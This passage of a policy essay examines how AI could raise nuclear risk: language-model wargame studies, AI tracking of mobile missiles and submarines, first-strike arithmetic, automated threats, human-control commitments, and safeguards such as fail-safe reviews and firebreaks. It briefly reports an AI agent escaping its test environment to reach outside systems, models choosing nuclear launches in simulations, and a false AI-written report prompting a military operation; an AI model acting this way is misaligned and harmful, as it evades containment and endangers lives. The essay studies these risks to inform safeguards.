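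*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has a similar design but does not concern crises. Participants discussed a decision with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice, before making a choice with real rewards. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their choices. This is a reason to doubt that leaders would simply adopt a model's recommendation. But officials in a crisis would have less time, and might be using a tool that their organisation had told them to trust.

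The crisis experiment would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of teams that make a nuclear threat. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. The experiment would need fewer teams to study more common decisions, such as raising the alert level. Even a large experiment would have limits. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial "yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

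The tested models are also out of date. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and earlier results are not a clear guide to how newer models will behave. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' game. But in Touchent's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 launched far more often than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 when its country was losing, and less often when the two sides were level. Touchent ran those tests on 1 March 2026 and published them in August, whereas the Pentagon has put a new model into service four days after its commercial release.

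## How AI in conventional forces can make nuclear rivals fear a first strike

AI could also make nuclear war more likely when it works as intended. In a crisis, if software helps one country find another's hidden missiles, the country that owns the missiles may fear that it will lose them unless it uses them, and its rival may come to think that it could win by attacking first.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile silos and air bases don't move, so an attacker knows where to aim. Several countries therefore also put missiles on large trucks or submarines, which they try to keep hidden.

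A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system. It has to succeed almost completely, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.6 percent if there are 100 launchers and 36 percent if there are 20. SIPRI likewise expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

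Experts disagree about how much technology has changed these odds. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines, leaving states unsure they could retaliate. In *The end of MAD?* (2025), which introduces a set of studies of these technologies, Glaser concludes that the United States' prospects of protecting itself by destroying a major rival's weapons are "poor and declining". AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also describes a disarming strike as nearly impossible today, but suggests that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

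### Finding mobile missiles

One good public demonstration of AI finding missiles in satellite images involved air-defence missiles, not nuclear ones. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China, which contained 16 known sites. In an earlier study of the same area, a neural network had picked out about 2,100 possible sites. People could check these in 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the images by eye, and they found two newer sites.

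Cannaday and colleagues used a better network, which cut the list to 354 places and still included all 16 real sites. They then added programs that looked for parts of a site, such as launch pads and missile trucks. This removed more than 85 percent of the remaining errors without losing a real site.

Cannaday and colleagues also explain that such searches are hard because a detector has to judge millions of small squares. Even one that is right 99 percent of the time would make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. Their method worked partly because the sites stay in one place and have a recognisable layout. A truck carrying a nuclear missile can leave its base and park in a tunnel or under trees, where there is no layout to recognise.

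Ordinary satellite photographs also require daylight and a clear sky. Radar works at night and through cloud, but one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view, according to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), which reproduces a proposal to study the problem. The first mode therefore loses a launcher when it stops, and an operator needs to know roughly where it stopped to find it with the second. AI could make the switch between modes faster, but it would have to succeed repeatedly for nearly every launcher.

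Even a correct detection soon goes out of date. Half an hour later, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be on any road within a 20-kilometre radius, which covers about 1,250 square kilometres. If a missile then took another half hour to arrive, the area would be four times as large. More satellites would reduce the time between images but not the missile's flight time.

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) concluded that China could not be sure its DF-31 missiles would survive an American nuclear attack, but that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat a proposed US radar system for tracking them. Satellites and software have improved greatly since then, but *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that more recent research still vastly underestimates the difficulty of tracking, because it assumes that the missiles' owners will operate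 them badly. Decoys also make the missiles harder to track.

In 1991, the US-led coalition diverted hundreds of air sorties to a largely fruitless hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, as Breaking Defense recounts. In the 2026 Iran war, drones circled overhead and tried to destroy hidden launchers before they could fire, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). This contest lasted months, so the drones evidently did not find every launcher quickly. Drones would have much more trouble staying in the air over Russia or China, whose air defences are far stronger.

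### Finding submarines

Submarines are easy to see in port but very hard to find once they dive. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that sound is still the main way to detect them and that they keep getting quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI could help pick out a submarine's faint sound from ocean noise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, that aimed to build software better than people at tracking tasks. It also suggests that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give early warning of submarines passing through.

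Even with better software, responding to fainter signals means missing fewer submarines but getting more false alarms. Stefanick notes that a search involves thousands or millions of judgements every hour. At a million judgements an hour and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the hunters would get 100 false alarms an hour. Collecting sound for longer or with a bigger array of microphones reduces both kinds of error, but the submarine keeps moving and ships can tow only so much equipment.

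The size of the ocean adds another difficulty. A standard formula gives the chance that a random search has found a moving submarine:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the time spent searching and T is the time needed to cover the whole area once. After one full coverage, the chance of finding the submarine is 63 percent, because it may have moved into water already searched. Reaching 95 percent takes three times as long. Suppose a hunter detects everything within 10 kilometres and travels at 20 kilometres an hour. Fifty such hunters would need about two months to cover 30 million square kilometres once. Ten could cover a coastal sea of one million square kilometres in ten days.

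This difference matters because American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs mostly in waters near home. There, Russian and Chinese aircraft, mines, ships and attack submarines can threaten forces hunting the missile submarines. Stefanick argues that AI and new sensors will help the defenders more than the hunters, since equipment is easier to install and maintain close to home.

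Wu (2011) judged in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that China's Type 094 missile submarine was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Newer versions are probably quieter. Stefanick cites a retired US Navy intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not count on finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

Radar satellites can sometimes detect traces that a submarine leaves on the surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably track one moving slowly at great depth. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. That is a long forecast given how fast AI is improving, but much of the argument depends on ocean noise and distance, which better software can't remove.

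### When striking first looks safer

A simple rule shows how tracking could matter even if it never became perfect. Suppose a country's leaders believe that their rival will attack with probability p. If they wait, their expected loss is p multiplied by the loss from being struck first. If they attack, they suffer the loss that comes from the rival's surviving weapons. Striking first looks better to them if

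p × C(struck first) > C(strike first)

where C is the expected loss in each case. The threshold, the value of p above which they would attack, is therefore

p* = C(strike first) / C(struck first)

Suppose the country would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival struck first and 80 if it struck first itself. The threshold is 0.8, so its leaders would strike first only if they were more than 80 percent sure that an attack was coming. If AI tracking allowed them to destroy more of the rival's missiles, the harm from striking first might be only 40, and the threshold would fall to 0.4. Leaders who thought an alarm was 50 percent likely to be real would wait in the first case and attack in the second.

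The rival can do the same calculation. Its leaders know that the other side now has less to lose by attacking, so they have more reason to expect an attack. They may also judge that they would lose more than before if they were struck first, because they would be unable to retaliate. If they raised their estimate of that loss from 100 to 125 and still expected to lose 80 by striking first, the probability of attack above which they would prefer to strike first would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. Fear of each other could bring both governments close to striking, although neither wanted a war.

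The rule leaves out other options that real leaders have, such as negotiating, putting forces on alert, or waiting and relying on their submarines. It counts only a country's own losses, so it ignores the millions of people a first strike would kill elsewhere. It also treats a certain loss of 40 as equal to a 40 percent chance of losing 100, whereas many leaders would rather take a chance on peace than start a nuclear war. And if losing even a few cities is intolerable, finding more missiles does little to make a first strike acceptable until the attacker can find nearly all of them. Nobody can measure the real thresholds, but they are probably much closer to 1 than 0.4 for any pair of countries with submarines at sea.

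### Why belief can be enough

Leaders act on their beliefs about how likely an attack is and what losses it would cause, so a rival's tracking system can frighten them even if it works badly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Western scholars thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that some Chinese strategists feared the same.

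Such fears are hard to disprove. Countries can count a rival's missiles and ships by satellite, but AI Frontiers points out that they can't measure its AI capability in the same way. To show that it could not track Chinese launchers, the United States would have to reveal what its sensors see, and China might still suspect it of hiding a better system. Similarly, American officials in the 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

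The country with the tracking system can also overestimate it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A government that believed it could destroy 99 out of 100 missile launchers, but could destroy only 80, would expect one to survive and face 20.

Fear of a first strike can lead a country to build more weapons even without a crisis. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and explains that a country can offset better tracking by building more weapons. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says China is on course to go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional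 weapons is probably one reason for this growth. A larger arsenal should make China more confident that it can retaliate, but it also gives American planners more missiles to worry about.

### Conventional strikes on shared systems

Conventional and nuclear forces can share weapons, radars, satellites and command posts. Because of this entanglement, a country could damage its rival's nuclear forces without trying to. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. An enemy that destroyed Iskander launchers to protect its troops would also destroy part of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

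AI adds to this danger mainly by letting forces strike more targets, faster. Suppose 1 percent of the targets the United States struck in a war with China also served China's nuclear forces, and American planners didn't know which ones. A campaign against 50 targets a day would hit one of them every two days on average. At the pace of the first day of the 2026 Iran war, when US forces struck 1,000 targets, it would hit about ten a day.

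China's leaders would see radars and communication links fail within hours of each other. An enemy preparing a nuclear attack would also want to destroy these systems, to delay warning and prevent an order to retaliate. The strikes might also have knocked out the sensors that could show no nuclear missiles were coming. American officers might see the same strikes as an ordinary attempt to weaken China's air defences. This would be inadvertent escalation, and it could happen even if every target had been correctly identified as a radar or command post.

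The same problem exists at sea, where conventional attack submarines and missile submarines may operate in the same waters. Stefanick warns that hunting attack submarines can threaten missile submarines. A navy using AI to track every submarine near its ships might follow or sink a missile submarine simply because it was nearby. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduces its conventional advantage.

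Attacks on nuclear forces have already happened without leading to nuclear war. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones to attack Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerial attacks that could lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think a nuclear strike would follow. The same attacks by the United States would have been much more alarming.

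The 2025 war between India and Pakistan is a closer comparison because both countries have nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure connected to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the war, but gives no details and does not say whether AI helped to choose the target. If the claim is right, Pakistan's restraint is some evidence that one such strike need not cause nuclear escalation, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of ten such strikes in a day.

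### Automated nuclear threats

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might automate part of the decision to launch its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take such risks with AI. A less confident country might hope that an automatic system would still launch its weapons after an attack had killed its leaders, which is what the Soviet Union designed its partly automated Perimeter system to do.

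Automation could also help an aggressor by making its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automating such threats makes people take them more seriously in *Delegating Destruction*.

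Their participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if its missiles or aircraft attacked Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

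The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public, each of whom read one version. Compared with those who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked 12.3 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose a NATO attack (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). Between 42 and 47 percent of participants still supported attacking, depending on the version.

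Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. They removed a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, because a person might be able to override a real system. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who read two versions of a scenario in random order, one in which the threat was automated and one in which it was not. The politicians were about nine points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for the automated system,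 or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The results for the public are good evidence that automation makes a threat more believable. The evidence that it makes governments back down is weaker, because the effect was clear in only two of the three experiments and one of those had a small sample. Participants also knew for certain that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing, which would probably weaken the effect.

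A believable threat of automatic retaliation could prevent a war. In the earlier example, tracking halved the attacker's expected loss from striking first, from 80 to 40. If the rival could convince the attacker that its remaining missiles would launch automatically, that expected loss might rise again, which would also raise the threshold for striking first.

But the machine could also start a war that no leader had chosen. If a system launched on any serious false alarm, and such alarms occurred on one day in 10,000, leaving it on through a 30-day crisis would carry a 0.3 percent risk of an accidental nuclear launch. The system in the experiment would be more dangerous, because it would also react to strike aircraft, which fly far more often than nuclear missiles. Making the threat more credible increases the danger if it encourages a government to invade a neighbour, because the invasion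 would create the crisis in which the system was switched on, and NATO might attack anyway.

### When better surveillance reassures

Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. If satellites show that a rival's missile trucks are still in their garages, leaders have less reason to fear an attack. In terms of the rule, tracking lowers p as well as the threshold. Suppose tracking cut the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, but leaders also lowered their estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.05 because they could see that nothing was happening. They would be much further from striking than before.

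AI can also protect nuclear forces. It can detect approaching submarines and warn a missile submarine to move away, and a country that can track a satellite's orbit can use software to plan when to move its missile trucks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation and that militaries want reliable systems, which should make them cautious about relying on AI for the most dangerous decisions.

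However, this surveillance mainly reassures the country doing the watching. The country being watched learns only that its rival knows where its missiles are. It may therefore move them out of their garages, and images of that movement will alarm the rival.

How often the satellites take images may therefore matter as much as how clear the images are. A daily image of each Chinese missile base could show American analysts that the trucks had not left, but it would be little help in targeting a truck that drove away after the image was taken. Continuous tracking would both reassure the United States and help it target the trucks, and China would have no way of knowing which purpose the United States had in mind.

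## What has kept humans in charge of nuclear use

A government that fears a disarming first strike has a reason to automate retaliation. Yet people still appear to control the launch decision in all nine nuclear-armed states, with Russia's Perimeter system as a partial exception. Seven of the nine have promised to keep humans in control, but these promises date from 2022 or later, so they can't explain the decades of human control before then. The older causes of that control matter more for predicting what happens next. Some will probably weaken as AI improves, and none does much to keep AI out of the information that leaders rely on.

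### The promises of 2022 to 2024

*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects official commitments to human control of nuclear weapons. Britain made the first in June 2022, when it promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. In August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, committing themselves to human control in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 repeated the commitment for the president's decisions, promising to keep a human "in the loop". These policy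 statements have no legal force, and a later government can change them on its own.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia for a similar statement, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. That September, at a summit on military AI in South Korea, countries including France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that used almost the same words as the 2022 paper. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, counts 63 endorsing countries. China and India did not endorse it.

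Some countries without nuclear weapons disliked the principle for a different reason. They worried that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that the United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI after their officials objected.

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The framework that accompanied it prohibited agencies from using AI to take a human out of the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. Su and colleagues quote a clause from the memorandum itself, which tells the government to develop ways of testing whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks, but that clause has little to do with who decides on a launch. Both documents bind only the executive branch, and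 a later president can withdraw them.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two rivals made this promise together, but it was shorter than the Western version and did not mention "informing" that decision. It appeared in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a signed agreement.

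Congress then put a version into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which declares it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. A president alone can't repeal a statute, so this is more durable than the other American texts. But it is a statement of policy worded with "should", and it covers how people carry out a decision, not how the president reaches one.

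### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution introduced by Mexico. It demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble also mentions risks other than autonomous launch, including hallucinations and shorter response times. The resolution is not legally binding.

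The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Russia's delegate called the resolution premature, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record of the debate. He said that states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter primarily among themselves. The lack of agreed definitions is a real problem, but Russia has made it harder to solve by opposing the use of terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements.

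France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Australia made a similar complaint about balance but voted for the resolution. Pakistan thought the text neglected risks outside NC3 and differences in how much nuclear-armed states disclose about their systems.

The American vote probably had as much to do with the UN as with nuclear weapons. The United States explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general by saying it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

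### Where the nine states stand

In October 2025, Su and colleagues counted Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia and India have since made statements. The table gives the most relevant wording from each country, as the Arms Control Association records it.

| Country | Commitment | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
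|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2022, repeated in May 2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed nearly the same wording in the Blueprint for Action (2024) | Yes |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, machine translation) | Unclear |
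| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | No |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Israel and North Korea | None | No |

China's position may be shifting. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" and did not repeat the explicit promise about nuclear use. The new wording could cover more weapons or commit China to less, depending on what counts as relevant. Saalman takes it as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and open to change.

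Israel has not promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, and it could hardly do so without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea has not made this promise either, which is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would carry out standing orders.

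### Why leaders have kept the decision

Nine countries with nearly the same outcome are too few to separate the possible causes statistically, but we can still ask which of those causes would remain if AI improved.

Leaders would probably keep humans in charge of nuclear use because they want to keep their own authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), who was in charge of arms control at the US State Department in 2020, calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because national leaders would be especially unwilling to hand this decision to a computer. The way India and China organise their nuclear forces supports the argument. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use. In China, according to a study that Saalman cites, orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the top military commission to the launch units,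 bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. Still, a leader who distrusted the officers in the chain of command might prefer a machine that couldn't refuse an order.

Automating the final order also gains most countries very little. American crews can already launch silo-based missiles within minutes of the president's order, so software could save little time. Letting a machine make the decision would also save the few minutes the president has to decide, but a country with submarines at sea has less need to rush because it can still retaliate later.

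Countries with close neighbours have less time to assess an incoming missile. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this time pressure as a significant incentive to add AI. But a faster computer would not necessarily have helped, because the missile could look the same on radar whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Pakistan would have gained more from waiting for the impact than from automating its response.

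Officers' distrust of opaque software is a weaker safeguard. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that AI for even routine tasks in his force had not yet been fully studied. The word "currently" suggests that his view could change with better technology. Officers also seem to trust AI much more to analyse data than to make decisions. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

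The age and isolation of NC3 networks have probably also slowed the adoption of AI. Some of the equipment is decades old, and designers deliberately cut the systems off from other networks, so an engineer can't simply connect a commercial model. But modernisation is replacing the old equipment, and isolation never ruled out simpler automation. The shortage of data from real nuclear crises will last longer, and it is a strong reason not to let a model judge whether to retaliate. It is less of an obstacle to software that tracks missiles or summarises reports, because tests and peacetime intelligence supply plenty of data for those tasks.

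Leaders' wish to keep their authority and the small benefit of automating the decision therefore seem to be the reasons for human control that are most likely to last. Neither gives leaders a reason to refuse AI that helps them understand a crisis, and those who want to make the decision themselves have good reason to want better information.

Even the final order might not stay under human control throughout a nuclear war. Ford suggests that once all-out war had begun, there might be "some logic" in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons without human approval, since speed would matter more than judgement. This would break the 2024 promise. The suggestion also depends on leaders knowing that the war could no longer be stopped, when some of their information might be wrong and the enemy might be willing to stop.

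### Perimeter, the partial exception

Ford writes that Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", was "apparently" designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff.

After the Cold War, Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on Perimeter, gave a more detailed account in which people had a larger role. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Karakaev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, and Ford believes it still is.

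The system's existence and purpose are therefore well established, but its present condition is unclear. Claims that it can launch without a crew, is always switched on, or now uses modern AI remain rumours.

If Yarynich was right, Perimeter automates the judgement that a nuclear attack has cut off the country's leaders, and leaves the decision to retaliate to whoever is on duty. That fits the explanation based on gains, because Soviet leaders accepted automation in the one situation where it offered them something they could not get otherwise. Perimeter might also have made them less hasty, because a leader who doubted a warning could wait for proof without giving up the ability to retaliate.

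The bunker crew would count as a human in the loop by any ordinary definition. But with the General Staff silent and probably only minutes to decide, the crew would have almost no way to check the system's output. Russia could truthfully say that human judgement was decisive, even though the crew's only evidence came from a machine.

### New rules and promises in 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter American rule in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft does not ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a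 separate bill eight days earlier.

Other parts of the draft might do more about false information. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. An independent testing office would have to check that the systems worked against opponents who adapt, but it might struggle to do so because the Pentagon had proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

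None of this was law by early December. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering additions to the annual defence bill, and the final text could drop or weaken the committee's rules.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. After the second meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

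These promises differ, because choosing one target out of a thousand is a military decision but not a major operation. It is unclear whether there is a written text that would settle the matter. The Reuters report mentions none and quotes no Chinese official.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional war. Its weak point is the word "involved". The strike on the school in Minab would have complied because people approved it, and so would the operation to board the Chinese ship, which people prepared after reading a false AI-written report.

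### Deciding and being informed

Four of the seven countries that have made commitments extend them to the information behind a nuclear decision. The 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents and the Senate committee's ban cover only the decision itself. No government has publicly explained which actions are critical to "informing" a leader. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

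Su and colleagues note that American officials use "NC3" for a broad set of infrastructure, including the systems that monitor the situation and plan nuclear use, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, so the same promise about NC3 would cover less in China. The United States also requires human control for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. It is unclear which standard should apply to a missile that can carry either kind of warhead.

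The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a useful minimum standard, under which decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A president with six minutes to decide might have the authority but not meet the other conditions.

Banning AI from preparing any information for nuclear decisions would be simpler, but it could make those decisions worse. Ford argues that it is only fair to compare AI with what a president has now, a limited menu of prepared options and a few minutes to choose. AI could help a president ask for a smaller strike, spare particular targets and see the likely civilian deaths. This is a reasonable argument for testing such tools, though a president would have little time to notice an option the software had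 left out. Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers, where software that picks the militarily best target might pick one that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces. A rule limited to NC3 would not cover that software.

### Fail-safe reviews

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in Rome and called for a treaty against "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Negotiating one would take years, and governments would have to agree on what counts as reckless. Most of the practical proposals are for smaller steps that a government could begin alone or with one rival.

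A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite an American one from 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that older reviews assumed systems would behave largely as designed and that people could test them adequately, which may not hold for AI. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to check whether someone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility is clear and whether people can interrupt automated processes. Reviewers would have to repeat these checks as the software changed.

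The most useful test of the indirect route to escalation would be to plant false reports in an exercise and track how far they get. If staff caught all 30 planted reports, they could still be missing up to about 10 percent of such reports in general. Showing that they miss no more than about 1 percent would take around 300 planted reports, all of them caught. This is feasible over several years of exercises, provided reviewers can follow a report from the analyst's desk to the commander's briefing. Reviewers who started at the warning centre would miss most of the places where language models are now used.

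Other governments could verify only that a review had taken place. A country could publish the law requiring it, the reviewers' names, the kinds of systems they examined and how many of their recommendations it had adopted. But it would keep the findings secret, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. A review makes a country's own forces safer even if its rivals don't believe the results.

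### Barriers between AI tools and nuclear command

Barriers, which some writers call firebreaks, limit what an AI tool can reach. For example, a one-way connection could let warning data flow out to an analysis program while physically preventing the program from sending anything back. Other barriers could stop a planning assistant from opening nuclear files or issuing commands. In support of such measures, the European Leadership Network cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside systems. The case shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, although, as the network acknowledges, it doesn't show that a model could break into nuclear command.

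Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks. These firebreaks would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles. An inspector can count silos, but letting a foreign inspector examine an NC3 network would expose connections that an attacker wants to find. Engineers could also change the software soon after an inspection. Governments could demonstrate a firebreak on a replica, which would show that the design worked but not that they had installed it in the real network. Domestic inspectors with security clearances could check the real network, but rivals would have to decide how far to trust them.

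Barriers are still worth building without verification, since they also protect against hackers. Their main limitation is that people can carry information around them. An officer could read an AI-written summary on a network with no connection to nuclear systems and then repeat it in a nuclear briefing. The people at the briefing would know the claim came from an AI only if a record of its source stayed attached to it at every step.

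### Telling the other side about incidents

A government could also agree to tell its rival when an AI error has led to a dangerous military movement. The European Leadership Network proposes dedicated procedures for AI-related incidents and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Washington and Moscow have made similar arrangements before, setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. A repository like the one in the Senate committee's draft would help, because a government can report only the incidents its staff have recorded.

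If American planes had come close to the Chinese ship before officials discovered the error, the officials could have quickly told Beijing that the planes were turning back and why. China could have checked the first part, which mattered most, by watching the planes. It couldn't have checked the explanation, and might have suspected that "the AI did it" was an excuse for a failed operation. A government's warning that its forces are withdrawing is therefore more credible than its account of a computer error. Similarly, satellites can often show whether an exercise took place when and where a government said it would, but not how much of it AI controlled.

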